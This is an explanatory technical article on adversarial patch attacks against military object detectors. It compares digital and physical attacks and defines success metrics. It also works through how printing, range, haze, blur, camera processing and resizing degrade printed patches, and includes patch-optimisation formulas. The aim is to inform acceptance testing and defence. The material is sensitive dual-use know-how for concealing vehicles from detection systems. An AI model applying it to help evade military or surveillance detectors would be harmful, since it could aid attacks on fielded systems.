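# Digital and physical adversarial attacks on military object detectors, and which results should count at acceptance

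## The two kinds of attack and how their success is measured

An adversarial attack on an object detector uses a pattern computed to make the detector miss an object that is present or report one that is absent. An object detector is a machine-learning model that draws boxes around the objects in an image and gives each box a class, such as "vehicle" or "person", and a confidence score. Armed forces use or plan to use these models in drones, surveillance systems and weapons, so their opponents have an interest in patterns that defeat them. Researchers usually test a pattern by pasting it into stored images. Far fewer have printed one, fixed it to a full-size vehicle and filmed it from a realistic distance. A military buyer who reads that an attack "succeeds 90% of the time" therefore needs to know which test produced the figure and what the testers counted.

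### What a detector outputs

*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual steps in object detection. The model computes many candidates from one image. Each has box coordinates, an objectness score $o$ between 0 and 1 (the model's confidence that the box contains any object) and a score $s_c$ for every class $c$. The final confidence is $p = o \cdot s_c$. The software discards every candidate whose final confidence is below a detection threshold. It then removes duplicates by keeping only the box with the higher final confidence when two overlap too much. Overlap is usually measured by intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes.

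The manufacturer or the user sets the detection threshold. Raising it reduces false detections but misses more real objects. To hide a vehicle, an attacker only has to push its score below the threshold, not to zero. To create a false detection, the attacker has to push the score of an empty patch of ground, or of the adversarial pattern itself, above the threshold. *DisPatch* (2025), a work on defences, calls these "creating" attacks and separates those that produce a phantom object of any class from those that produce a chosen one. Hiding protects the vehicle, while a phantom wastes the other side's attention or ammunition, and a test of one kind of attack provides little information about the other.

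### Changing the pixels or changing the scene

A digital attack alters the pixel values of an image after the camera has recorded it. A physical attack places a manufactured object in the scene, which the camera then records. Digital attacks "presume full access to the images", according to *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021). The US standards institute NIST (2025) lists this capability in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning as "testing data control", the power to add perturbations to the data that a deployed model processes. A physical attacker does not need this access. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) regard physical attacks as the greater worry because the attacker only has to put something in front of the camera.

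Direct pixel access is realistic when an opponent has compromised the image link, for example the camera's firmware, the radio channel that carries video to a ground station, or the server on which analysts run a detector over archived satellite images. It is much less realistic against a munition whose camera and processor share one housing and have no outside data link. A truck's crew cannot alter those pixels directly, though it can cover the truck's roof. An intruder who can alter a video feed could also freeze or replace the picture, so a subtle pattern is useful mainly to someone who wants the tampering to go unnoticed.

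Most published digital tests, however, are meant to predict how a physical attack would perform, not to model an intruder. In an image-insertion test, the researcher pastes a bounded pattern, called an adversarial patch, over the target in a stored image as a substitute for a printed patch. The prediction can be wrong. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) attached printed patches to seven objects (three road signs, a laptop and some stationery) and took about 305 pictures of each. For comparison, they warped the flat pattern to fit each viewpoint and pasted it into a computer reconstruction of the same scene. The overall success rates were similar, at 45% for the printed patches and 52% for the pasted ones. But within one metre and at angles of 45° or more, the pasted patches succeeded 59.85% of the time and the printed ones 0.19%. These figures do not carry over to a drone's detector, because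 the distances were only a few metres and the model attacked was an image classifier, which labels a whole picture and draws no boxes. They do show that a patch with a reasonable average success rate can almost never work in one set of viewing conditions.

### What the attacker knows

An attacker's knowledge of the model is separate from his access to the pixels. NIST defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model but may be able to submit images and see its outputs. Grey-box attacks fall in between.

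With white-box access, an attacker can calculate how a small change to each pixel of the patch would change the detector's score, and so improve the patch step by step. Du and colleagues assume this access because it is the worst case for the defender. They say an attacker would have it if the detector came from a known open-source implementation, or if the attacker had obtained a copy and reverse-engineered it. In a military setting, that copy could come from a captured drone. Without such access, attackers usually optimise the patch against a substitute model and hope that the effect transfers.

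A patch often loses much of its effect against a detector it was not optimised for. Bagley and colleagues optimised a patch against YOLOv2, an early member of a widely used family of fast detectors. Pasted onto images of people, it cut that detector's average precision (an accuracy score, defined below) from 100 to 16.28. Against YOLOv5x, a later and larger model not used in the optimisation, the score fell only to 77.83, and a patch of random pixels alone lowered it to 88.40. The same team also ran black-box tests with physical patches, but left out the figures because the transfer was "not good enough to be reported". Such omissions are a reason to suspect that published black-box results are better than typical ones.

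### Mean average precision and attack success rate

Mean average precision (mAP) is the standard summary of a detector's accuracy. A reported box counts as a true positive (TP) if it has the right class and overlaps a labelled object sufficiently, usually with an IoU of at least 0.5. Other boxes are false positives (FP), and labelled objects without a match are false negatives (FN). Precision and recall are

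$$P = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad R = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}.$$

As the detection threshold falls, recall rises and precision generally drops. Average precision is the area under the resulting curve, $AP = \sum_i (R_{i+1}-R_i)\,P_{i+1}$, and mAP is its mean over the classes. The effect of an attack is then

$$\Delta mAP = mAP_{\text{clean}} - mAP_{\text{patched}}.$$

This is a reasonable way to compare two patches on the same images, but it describes an attack's effect poorly because it lumps misses, false detections and misplaced boxes together. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026), which studies patches in radar images, therefore adds the false negative rate, $FN/(TP+FN)$, and the number of false positives per image.

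Cao and colleagues object that mAP also overstates attacks. A patch on a pedestrian may break one good box into several bad ones, or shrink it to the upper body. No box then reaches an IoU of 0.5 and mAP can fall almost to zero, although the detector still detects the person and a self-driving car would still brake. The objection also applies to an analyst at a screen, who will find a tank inside an inaccurate box. It is weaker for a weapon that steers towards the centre of the box, because a displaced box could make it miss.

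The attack success rate looks simpler:

$$ASR = \frac{\text{trials in which the attack has its intended effect}}{\text{all trials}}.$$

An attack's success rate depends on how "trial" and "effect" are defined. For hiding attacks, a common success rate is one minus the share of labelled objects that the detector still matches, which has the same overlap problem. Cao and colleagues propose a stricter rule, under which an image counts as a success only if at least one person in it has no overlapping box. They applied both rules to patches from an earlier method, T-SEA. For a patch optimised against YOLOv2 and tested on YOLOv3, the rate was 52% under the usual rule and 36% under the strict one. For a patch optimised against YOLOv3 and tested on YOLOv4, it was 30% under the usual rule and 35% under the strict one. The strict rule can give the higher rate because it counts images, where one person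 without an overlapping box is enough, while the usual rule counts people.

Attacks that cause false detections need their own definition of success. *DisPatch* uses 873 photographs from APRICOT, a collection of pictures of printed patches in real scenes, and follows APRICOT's rule that an attack succeeds if the detector reports at least one wrong box with a confidence over 0.3 and an IoU of 0.1 with the patch. Raising the confidence cut-off to 0.5 could only lower the success rate on the same photographs or leave it unchanged.

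### Measures built on the objectness score

Du and colleagues, who also filmed printed patches on real cars from above, proposed three measures that start from the objectness score. In an image-insertion test every object has a score without the patch, $s_k$, and a score with it, $\tilde{s}_k$. The average objectness reduction rate is the mean relative drop over all $n$ objects:

$$AORR = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{s_k-\tilde{s}_k}{s_k}.$$

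Outdoors there are no such pairs. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, explain that the light, the viewpoint and the position of the vehicle all shift between a flight with the patch and a flight without it. The objectness score ratio avoids the problem by comparing two means. With $\tilde{s}_f$ for the car's score in frame $f$ of the film with the patch, and $s_g$ for its score in frame $g$ of the film without it,

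$$OSR = \frac{\text{mean of } \tilde{s}_f \text{ over all frames with the patch}}{\text{mean of } s_g \text{ over all frames without it}}.$$

A stronger hiding attack gives a higher AORR and a lower OSR, but the two measures can show different reductions for the same attack. Suppose that one car's score falls from 0.9 to 0.1 and another's stays at 0.6. The AORR is the mean of the two cars' proportional reductions, 0.89 and 0, which is 0.44. The OSR is the mean score after the attack divided by the mean score before it, 0.35/0.75, or 0.47, which is a reduction of 53%.

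Neither figure reveals whether the detector still reported the car. The normalised detection rate does, for a stated threshold $\tau$ on the objectness score:

$$NDR_\tau = \frac{\text{share of frames with the patch in which } \tilde{s}_f \ge \tau}{\text{share of frames without the patch in which } s_g \ge \tau}.$$

If a car scores 0.90 in every clean frame and 0.45 in every patched frame, the OSR is 0.5. At a threshold of 0.4, the detector reports the car in every frame, clean or patched, so the NDR is 1 and the attack success rate is 0%. At a threshold of 0.5, it reports the car in none of the patched frames, so the NDR is 0 and the attack success rate is 100%, even though the patch, the car and the film are the same. Real scores vary from frame to frame, so the NDR changes gradually with the threshold, and Du and colleagues therefore plot the NDR against the threshold. A buyer can read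 the NDR from such a curve at the threshold the fielded system will use, but cannot work it out from a single success rate measured at a different threshold.

### Clean baselines and random patterns

Detectors miss objects even when no one is attacking them. Without any patch, Woo and Lee's car detector reached an mAP of 56.22% on clean overhead images, but only 34.15% when software added effects such as rain, fog and snow to the same images. Anyone who compared a patch's results in bad weather with the fair-weather baseline would therefore attribute to the patch a 22-point drop that the weather caused. To account for failures that occur without a patch, Yuan and Zhang subtract the model's failure rate without the patch from the success rate with it, for each range of distance and angle. They call the difference the attack gain.

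The choice of baseline can also hide a poor detector. Bagley and colleagues use the detector's own output on clean images as the correct answer, so its clean score is exactly 100 and objects it missed on those images are not counted. Ratios can also hide poor detection, since a detection rate that falls from 100% to 50% and one that falls from 20% to 10% both give an NDR of 0.5.

A clean baseline still leaves open why the score fell. Any sheet on a car roof covers part of the car. A random-pattern control, an unoptimised pattern of the same size in the same position, shows how much of the effect is mere covering. Woo and Lee's results for pasted roof patches, in fair weather, show how large that share can be:

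| Pattern pasted on the car roof | mAP (%) | AORR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.22 | – |
| Random | 20.01 | 29.06 |
| Optimised without simulated weather | 5.98 | 72.59 |
| Optimised with simulated weather | 4.10 | 53.76 |

The patch optimised without weather lowers the detector's mAP by 50 points, and the random patch lowers it by 36. Woo and Lee conclude that the optimised patterns, rather than simple covering, are the main cause of the drop. Their AORR values support this conclusion, but their mAP values for the roof patch do not. Which optimised patch is stronger also depends on the measure.

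The effect of covering part of the target varies with the target and the detector, so no one can assume a value for it. In tests on images of people by Bagley and colleagues, YOLOv2 scored 92.23 with the random patch and 16.28 with the optimised one, while DETR, a detector of a different design, fell to 77.68 and 50.61 respectively. The control patch must also match the optimised one in everything but content. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) achieves this digitally by using a fixed random seed to put every patch in the same places. Bagley and colleagues did so physically by mounting a screen on life-size cardboard figures and switching between optimised patches, random noise and plain black without moving anything. Du and colleagues tested random patterns only digitally, so their outdoor results cannot separate the effect of optimisation from that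 of covering.

A strong result from the random pattern is bad news for a buyer, because it means an opponent needs only a sheet of the right size and no knowledge of the model. The remedy is to train the detector on partly covered vehicles before addressing patterns designed to fool it.

### What an acceptance decision asks of a test

Research papers mostly compare patterns on the same images, and a drop in mAP is a good enough measure for that. At acceptance, the buyer has a narrower question, which is whether this system will still detect the required targets, at its operating threshold and ranges, while an opponent with plausible access tries to prevent it. To answer it, the buyer needs detection rates with and without the pattern at that threshold, separate counts of misses and false detections, and a plain statement of what the attackers knew and could access.

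Evidence of this kind is scarce. *SABER*, a programme run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, aims to build a red team (a group that attacks a system in order to test it) for battlefield AI. DARPA says testers usually try these attacks under "relatively pristine control compared to what might be expected on a battlefield". It also says that nobody has practically demonstrated them in operational settings, and that the risk to fielded systems is largely unknown.

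## Why a pattern that works in an image file can fail outdoors

An image-insertion test skips most of what happens to a pattern between the attacker's computer and the detector. For an outdoor attack, a printer must reproduce the colours, someone must fix the sheet in place, and light from it must travel through the air and a lens to a sensor. The camera's software then alters the picture, a radio link may compress it, and the detection software usually shrinks it. Each step can remove or change detail that the attacker optimised, and simple arithmetic gives a fair estimate of several of these losses.

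### Printing, size and placement

A file can contain colours that no printer can reproduce, and printers alter many of the others. The light and the camera then alter the printed colours again. *TRAP* (2026), a study of patches against models that control robots, reports that a patch optimised only on a computer "generally fails to retain its adversarial effectiveness" after printing. To narrow the gap, the researchers printed a board of reference colours, photographed it and trained a small neural network to predict the photographed colour from the colour in the file. They then optimised the patch using the predicted colours. This correction works only for one printer, one camera and one kind of light. A crew that prints a pattern for a truck roof can measure its own printer, but it rarely knows which camera will film the truck or in what light.

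Du and colleagues optimised their roof patch as a grid of 200 × 160 pixels and printed it at 1189 × 841 mm, so each pixel became a rectangle of about 6 × 5 mm. The sheet is 13% longer for its width than the file, so printing stretched the pattern, cropped it or left a margin.

Placement matters more for patterns beside a vehicle than for patterns on it. Du and colleagues laid three strips, each 3.2 m long and 20 cm wide, around a car. If the driver stops half a metre from the intended spot, the strips' position relative to the car changes, whereas a roof patch moves with the car. Woo and Lee suggest this is one reason such strips can work well in image files but less well outdoors, though they did not test this.

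### Distance, angle and pixels on target

Pixels on target, here the number of image pixels that the pattern spans, set an upper limit on the detail that can reach the detector. Suppose that a camera's image is $W$ pixels wide and covers a horizontal angle $\phi$. A pattern of width $L$ at distance $R$, facing the camera, then spans

$$n = \frac{W L}{2R\tan(\phi/2)} \text{ pixels.}$$

Assuming a 70-degree field of view, a camera filming from 122 m (400 feet) directly overhead captures a strip of ground 2 × 122 × tan 35° ≈ 171 m wide. In video 1920 pixels wide, each pixel covers 8.9 cm, so a print 1.2 m wide spans 13 to 14 pixels. A patch optimised at 200 pixels wide is therefore recorded at about 14. A camera needs at least two pixels to record one light stripe and one dark one, so detail that repeats more often than about every 18 cm disappears.

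A flat pattern on a roof also looks shorter from the side. When the camera is at an angle $\theta$ above the horizon, the pattern's length $L$ along the line of sight appears as $L\sin\theta$, while its width stays the same. Half the length remains at 30° and about a quarter at 15°. A drone at constant height $h$ is also farther away at low angles, because $R = h/\sin\theta$. At a height of 122 m and an angle of 30°, the distance is 244 m. A square print 1.2 m on each side then spans less than 7 pixels across and little more than 3 along the line of sight, an eighth of the pixels it covers from directly above. Patterns on a vehicle's side are instead hardest to see from overhead. Bagley and colleagues attribute much of the loss of effect in physical attacks to these changes of scale.

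### Air and light

Air reduces the contrast between the light and dark parts of a pattern. Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Full-Distance Evasion of Pedestrian Detectors in the Physical World*, describe the effect with a standard formula. If an object has colour $I_0$ close up, its colour at distance $R$ is

$$I_R = I_0\,e^{-\beta R} + S\,(1-e^{-\beta R}),$$

where $S$ is the colour of the skylight and $\beta$ is the rate at which the air scatters light. The first term is the object's own light, weakened on the way. The second is skylight that the air scatters towards the camera. For two colours $a$ and $b$ in the same pattern the skylight term is identical, so it cancels when one subtracts them:

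$$a_R - b_R = (a_0 - b_0)\,e^{-\beta R}.$$

Visibility $V$ is usually defined as the distance at which contrast has fallen to 2%, so $e^{-\beta V} = 0.02$ and $\beta = 3.912/V$. At a range of 3 km in 10 km visibility, $\beta R = 1.17$ and about 31% of the contrast remains. The formula assumes that the air is equally hazy along the whole path, which is a poor assumption for a drone above a layer of ground fog.

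These are the values for the 1.2 m print and the 70-degree camera, seen face on:

| Distance | Pixels across the print | Finest recordable repeat | Contrast left, 10 km visibility | Contrast left, 1 km visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 27 | 9 cm | 98% | 79% |
| 122 m | 13.5 | 18 cm | 95% | 62% |
| 500 m | 3.3 | 73 cm | 82% | 14% |
| 3 km | 0.5 | 4.4 m | 31% | almost none |

In clear air, then, as distance increases, a wide-angle camera has too few pixels on the print long before haze matters. With a zoom lens set to a 3.3-degree field of view, the print at 3 km again spans 13.5 pixels, but its contrast is still only 31% because a lens cannot restore light that the air has scattered.

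Sun and shade also change how the pattern looks. Cheng and colleagues model a camera's exposure by multiplying each colour value, from 0 to 1, by $2^{\theta_e}$ and capping the result at 1. At $\theta_e = 1$, one step of overexposure, values of 0.6 and 0.9 both become 1, so the difference between them is lost. A shadow across half a roof makes one half of the pattern darker than the other. Woo and Lee acknowledge that their simulated weather leaves out moving shadows, as well as buildings or trees that cover part of a patch.

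### Lens and motion blur

Detail too fine for the sensor can show up in the image as false stripes, called moiré. To prevent this, many cameras have a filter in front of the sensor that blurs the light. Each sensor element blurs the image further by averaging the light that falls on it. The combined blur is the same size on the sensor at every range, so it removes a larger share of a patch's detail as the patch gets farther away and its image shrinks. Shrinking the patch in software doesn't reproduce this effect correctly.

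Movement during the exposure adds more blur. A drone flying at 15 m/s travels 15 cm in a hundredth of a second, which smears the image by 1.7 pixels at 8.9 cm per pixel. At a thousandth of a second the smear is negligible. Rotation is a greater problem with a zoom lens. Unless a stabilised mount compensates, a camera turning at 10° per second smears the image in a hundredth of a second by about 2 pixels with the 70-degree lens and almost 60 with the 3.3-degree lens. Motion blur removes detail along the direction of movement but leaves stripes parallel to it intact, so a pattern may remain visible when the drone approaches from one direction but not from another.

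### Camera processing, compression and resizing

The sensor's raw measurements pass through an image signal processor, which fills in missing colours, removes noise and corrects the white balance. *All You Need is RAW* (2021) explains that in hardware processors these steps are proprietary and users do not know how they behave. The steps are also not differentiable, so an attacker cannot directly calculate how a small change to the patch would change the finished picture. White-box access to the detector does not include access to the image signal processor.

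Different image processors can turn the same input into quite different pictures. *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021) altered raw images to attack a classifier through one chosen processor. Each processor turned the same altered image into a different pattern of colour changes, and the attacks carried over to other processors less than 8% of the time. These attacks were designed to be specific to one processor, so the figure shows what is possible rather than how a printed patch normally behaves.

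*Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested printed patches with six cameras. One participant carried a patch and another stood nearby without one. The detector's results for people without a patch hardly changed from camera to camera. AdvPatch, a well-known earlier pattern, hid its carrier in 35% of the pictures from a Canon, 20% each from a Sony, a Huawei and a Samsung, 10% from a Redmi and none from an iPhone. Each percentage is based on 20 pictures, so the gap between the Canon and the iPhone is probably real, but the gap between 10% and 20% is only two pictures.

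In digital tests by Wei and colleagues, all four simulated camera settings raised AdvPatch's success rate, from 19.7% to between 22.9% and 38.3%. The settings also raised the rate for random noise, from 7.3% to between 8.5% and 14.9%, so part of AdvPatch's increase is probably an ordinary loss of detection accuracy. Wei and colleagues call camera processing a natural defence, but these results don't support that as a general rule.

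In the same physical tests, JPEG compression lowered the success rate of the strongest patch only from 95.8% to 93.3%, and it raised the rates of two weaker versions from about 70% to about 90%. This is surprising because compression saves space mainly by storing fine detail coarsely, which should weaken a finely detailed patch. A poor radio link forces much heavier compression of a drone's video, so results from still photographs do not show how well a patch would work on a live feed.

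Last, the software usually resizes the picture to fit the model. Wei and colleagues' detector takes 640 × 640 pixel images, and Woo and Lee's takes 256 × 256. Shrinking a frame from 1920 to 640 pixels wide divides every length by three. The print filmed from 122 m then spans 4.5 pixels instead of 13.5, and the finest repeat the image can show grows from 18 cm to 53 cm. At 256 pixels wide, the whole print spans less than two pixels. Some systems instead cut the frame into tiles and run the detector on each tile at full resolution, which avoids this loss of detail but needs more computing power. The same patch could therefore work against one drone and fail against another with an identical camera and detector, because their software prepares the frames differently.

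### Averaging over random views

*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced the most common remedy, expectation over transformation (EOT), because earlier attacks stopped working when the angle or viewpoint changed. Instead of optimising the pattern for one picture, the attacker minimises the average loss over many random views. For a patch $P$ this is

$$P^* = \arg\min_P\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim X,\;t\sim T}\big[L(x, t(P))\big].$$

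Here $x$ is a stored image, $t$ is a random change such as a rotation, $T$ is the distribution from which the software draws these changes, and $L$ is the loss when the changed patch is in the image. In a hiding attack, $L$ can be the detector's score for the target. The software can't compute the average loss exactly, so at each step it draws a few random changes and adjusts the patch to lower the loss under them. The original method also limits the average difference between the altered and unaltered objects. Patch attacks usually drop this limit because a patch is visible anyway.

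EOT prepares a patch only for changes the designer included in $T$. Yuan and Zhang list the usual changes as rotation, scaling, shifts of position, perspective and brightness. Du and colleagues used random scaling, rotation by up to 20°, brightness changes and noise of up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and contrast factors from 0.8 to 1.2. They left out perspective, blur, compression and camera processing. When visibility is 10 km, air alone reduces contrast to 0.8 of its original value at about 570 m. Their contrast range is therefore ample for the 40 to 60 m at which they filmed, but it would not cover a drone at 3 km.

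A patch can also have a high average success rate while failing completely in some views. If one random view in ten is from a low angle, a patch that never works from that angle can still succeed in 90% of all views. The optimiser is unlikely to improve the low-angle result if doing so would greatly reduce success from other angles.

### Printability and smoothness

Two further terms discourage patterns that printing or distance would spoil. Du and colleagues minimise, for each training image,

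$$\max(\tilde S) + \delta\cdot NPS(P) + \gamma\cdot TV(P),$$

where $\max(\tilde S)$ is the highest objectness score in the image and the weights are $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 2.5$. The non-printability score (NPS) adds up, over all pixels $\mathbf p_{u,v}$ of the patch, the distance to the nearest colour in a set $C$ of printable ones:

$$NPS(P) = \sum_{u,v}\;\min_{\mathbf c\in C}\lVert \mathbf p_{u,v}-\mathbf c\rVert_2 .$$

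The non-printability score is zero when the printer can produce every colour in the patch. It does not measure whether the printer will put the right colour in the right place, or how the sheet will look in evening light, after a week of sun or through a particular camera. The set $C$ of printable colours is also specific to one printer and one kind of paper.

Total variation (TV) measures how much neighbouring pixels differ. For one pixel in one colour channel, let $d_1$ be the difference between its value and that of the next pixel in the same row, and $d_2$ the difference between its value and that of the next pixel in the same column. Then

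$$TV(P) = \sum \sqrt{d_1^2 + d_2^2},$$

where the sum runs over all pixels and all three colour channels.

A total variation (TV) penalty favours a few large blocks of colour, which a distant camera can still record, over a fine chequerboard, whose many edges give it a high TV. But the formula doesn't include distance or pixel size, so a patch gets the same penalty whether the camera is 10 m or 1 km away. It also penalises sharp edges between large blocks, although these remain quite clear at a distance.

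Woo and Lee varied $\gamma$, the weight of the smoothness term, for strips pasted around cars. Without the term, the strips reduced objectness scores by 33% on average. The reduction was 81% at a weight of 1 and 79% at 2.5, then fell to 54% at 20 and 47% at 40, where the pattern was almost a single colour. All of these tests inserted the strips into images digitally, so easier printing cannot explain the gain. Smoothness plausibly helped because their software shrinks every image to 256 × 256 pixels, which destroys fine detail even without a printer or a real camera. They kept the weight of the printability term fixed, so their results do not show what it contributes.

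### Modelling the camera

Cheng and colleagues measured how air, blur and camera filters change a printed image, rather than guessing with random changes. They photographed 54 printed images on five days, at seven distances from 4 to 40 m, and fitted a model of these effects with only 15 adjustable parameters. Most earlier work had simulated distance just by shrinking the patch. Measured against real photographs, that method's error rose from about 0.11 to 0.16 as the distance grew, while the fitted model's error stayed near 0.11.

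They then optimised patches against YOLOv5, printed them on sheets of 72 × 50 cm and had people hold them at 3.5 to 41 m from a phone camera:

| How the patch was made | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Random pattern | 5% |
| Distance simulated by shrinking only | 22% |
| The same, with random colour and noise changes 3 times as large | 10% |
| The same, with random colour and noise changes 10 times as large | 8% |
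| With the fitted imaging model | 65% |
| With the fitted model and separate optimisation of coarse and fine detail | 74% |

Larger random changes made the patch worse. The optimiser had to allow for colours and noise that rarely occur, and the changes still did not include blur, which does occur.

The last row concerns a conflict between ranges. The detector receives both coarse and fine detail at short range but only coarse detail at long range, and the coarse pattern that works best at long range differs from the one that works best at short range. Cheng and colleagues therefore fitted the coarse pattern mainly to long range and then the fine detail mainly to short range. The conflict remained in a further test at other distances, where the patch succeeded 39% of the time at 5 m and 41% at 9 m, but 93% to 98% of the time between 15 and 28 m.

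The success rate depends on the usual IoU requirement of 0.5. For clothing made with the same method, the rate against YOLOv5 fell from 76% to 38% when Cheng and colleagues removed the overlap requirement, because the detector was drawing small boxes around human-like shapes in the pattern, which then counted as detections. The model's term for air is also almost untested, because air removes less than 2% of the contrast at 40 m in 10 km visibility. That term may have been correcting for other colour shifts.

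*Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) concludes that digital optimisation cannot ensure physical success and that attackers must optimise the patch in the real scene, by projecting it onto the object and filming the result. The researchers cite the pixel differences they measured between digital patches and their prints through three cameras, and the fact that most pixels in a real scene change from moment to moment. But when Cheng and colleagues tested their patch digitally, using the fitted model of the imaging chain, they predicted a 73% success rate, and the printed patch achieved 74%. A good model made physical optimisation unnecessary, at least up to 41 m and with a known camera.

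Wei and colleagues dealt with the harder case of an unknown camera. They trained a neural network to imitate an image processor with adjustable settings. Their software then alternated between 20 steps that improved the patch and 20 steps that searched for the camera settings that weakened it most. The printed patch succeeded in 90% to 100% of pictures on each of the six cameras, averaging 96%. A version trained without the simulated processor averaged 70%, and one trained with random camera settings did no better, at 68%. The simulation leaves out exposure time, aperture and sensor sensitivity. Even so, a buyer should not take AdvPatch's failure on the iPhone as a sign that the iPhone's processing protects the detector, since the improved patch succeeded in every iPhone picture.

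All of these physical tests were done at much shorter ranges than those at which a surveillance drone works. *Generating Adversarial Patches for Physical Camouflage* (Hübner and Schwegmann, 2025), a review of patches for military use, still lists physical constraints and a changing environment among the practical difficulties. The same conference volume, SPIE's *Target and Background Signatures XI* (2025), also has papers on how atmospheric effects change the output of AI classifiers and on the size and position of patches, so defence researchers have begun to study these factors separately.

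### The detector loses detail too

Distance, haze and blur remove detail from the target as well as from the pattern. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, YOLOv5 missed 2% of people without a patch at 38 m, 29% at 45 m and 98% at 50 m. The adversarial patch's 100% success rate at 50 m is therefore almost no evidence that the patch caused the misses.

A vehicle is larger than the pattern on its roof, so it stays recognisable at longer range. From 122 m, a car 4.5 m long spans about 51 pixels in the 1920-pixel video. After the video is shrunk to 640 pixels, the car spans about 17 and the 1.2 m print about 4.5. At some ranges, the detector may therefore still find clean cars when the print has become a few blocks of colour. An optimised pattern would have little advantage there over a plain sheet of the same size, unless its designer had optimised those few blocks for that range. These ranges depend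 on the detector, the lens and the resizing, and a buyer can find them only by filming clean and patterned vehicles at the same distances. An attack's failure at long range counts in the system's favour only where the system still detects the clean vehicle.

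## Tests that paste the pattern into stored images

In an image-insertion test, the tester runs the detector on clean images in which people have marked the targets, then on copies in which software has fitted the pattern to each target. Nothing else in the images has changed, so the pattern must have caused any difference between the two runs.

### Comparing the same targets with and without the pattern

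Let $n_{dd}$ be the number of targets that the detector finds in both runs, $n_{dm}$ the number it finds in the clean images but misses with the pattern, and $n_{md}$ the number it misses in the clean images but finds with the pattern. Yeghiazaryan, Namburu and colleagues (2024), in *Texture- and Shape-Based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection*, combine these counts into an effective attack success rate:

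$$EASR=\frac{n_{dm}-n_{md}}{n_{dd}+n_{dm}}.$$

Suppose a detector finds 80 of 100 vehicles in the clean images. With the pattern in place, it misses 30 of those 80 but finds 5 that it had missed before. The net loss is 25 vehicles, so the EASR is 25/80, or 31%. Counting only the 30 losses would give 38%. If both runs cover the same targets at the same threshold, the EASR equals one minus the normalised detection rate, so a buyer can convert one figure into the other.

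These tests also take little computing. In *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection*, Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020) needed about 30 hours on one consumer graphics card to optimise each patch, which they could then paste into hundreds of test images. A manufacturer can therefore repeat such a test every time it retrains the detector. It should optimise new patches each time, because an opponent who obtained the new version would do the same. Reusing the old patches shows only whether the detector now resists those patches.

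The resulting score is not a field failure rate. That rate depends on how often each set of conditions occurs and on how often the detector fails in it:

$$\text{field miss rate}=\sum_c w_c\,m_c,$$

where $w_c$ is the share of encounters that take place in conditions $c$ (a certain range, angle, camera and weather) and $m_c$ is the miss rate in those conditions. An image collection has its own mix of conditions, which seldom matches a military user's. Pasting also skips the printer, the air and the lens, so the measured miss rates may be wrong even for conditions that the images do cover. A high score does establish that the detector is sensitive to the pattern, which is reason enough to print the pattern and test it outdoors. A low score clears the detector only of the patches that the tester tried.

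### Size and placement

Adhikari and colleagues, most of them at the Dutch research organisation TNO, wanted to use patches to hide large military assets such as aircraft, which are hard to cover with camouflage nets. They knew of no earlier patches that hid objects from detectors in aerial images. They attacked YOLOv2 on images from Google Earth and satellites. Like Bagley and colleagues, they scored the detector against its own output on the clean images, here at a threshold of 0.4, so its average precision (AP) on those images is 100%.

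| Patch | Width and height, as a share of the aircraft's box | AP with random pattern | AP with optimised pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, on the aircraft | 20% | 52.3% | 5.6% |
| Small, on the aircraft | 10% | 94.0% | 37.8% |
| Large, beside the aircraft | 20% | 99.0% | 83.3% |

The large patch hides aircraft best, but the small one is better evidence that optimisation works. At the large size, a random pattern covers 4% of the box and lowers the detector's AP by almost half. At the small size, a random pattern does little harm, and the optimised one lowers AP by a further 56 points. A version of the small patch in duller colours was much weaker, and splitting it into two smaller patches did not help.

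Adhikari and colleagues also shrank the large patch to the small size. It then outperformed the random pattern by 23.6 points, less than half the margin of the patch designed for that size. A crew that prints a pattern at the wrong scale could similarly lose much of its effect. The team did not print any of the patches but expected a real one to have "a similar effect". That is doubtful, because patches lose some of their effect when they are printed and photographed.

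Their weak result for a patch beside the target does not hold for every arrangement. Woo and Lee pasted three strips around each car, on two sides and one end. Their detector's mAP fell from 56.22% on clean images to 7.46%, close to the 5.98% they measured with a patch on the roof. With strips on the two sides only, it fell to 10.85%. Random strips lowered it to 27.28% with three strips and 39.65% with two. Since random strips do so much harm without covering any of the car, the detector must rely heavily on the ground around it. A manufacturer could reduce that dependence by training the detector on images of cars against more varied backgrounds.

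### Range, vehicle type and sensor

In a later TNO study, *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, Van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf (2024) computed one faint overlay and added it to every frame of real footage of military vehicles at long range. They call the overlay a patch, although it covers the whole picture and could not be attached to a vehicle. It changes each pixel by at most $\varepsilon = 8/255$, about 3% of the full brightness range, which an untrained viewer does not notice.

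To compute the overlay $n$, the attacker takes the loss function $L$ that trained the detector and replaces the correct labels with an empty list, $\varnothing$. Each step changes the overlay so that the detector's output for a training image $x$ moves closer to "no objects":

$$n \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}\!\left(n-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\frac{\partial L(x+n;\varnothing)}{\partial n}\right).$$

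Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and clipping keeps every pixel change within the limit. This is a white-box attack because computing the derivative requires the detector's parameters.

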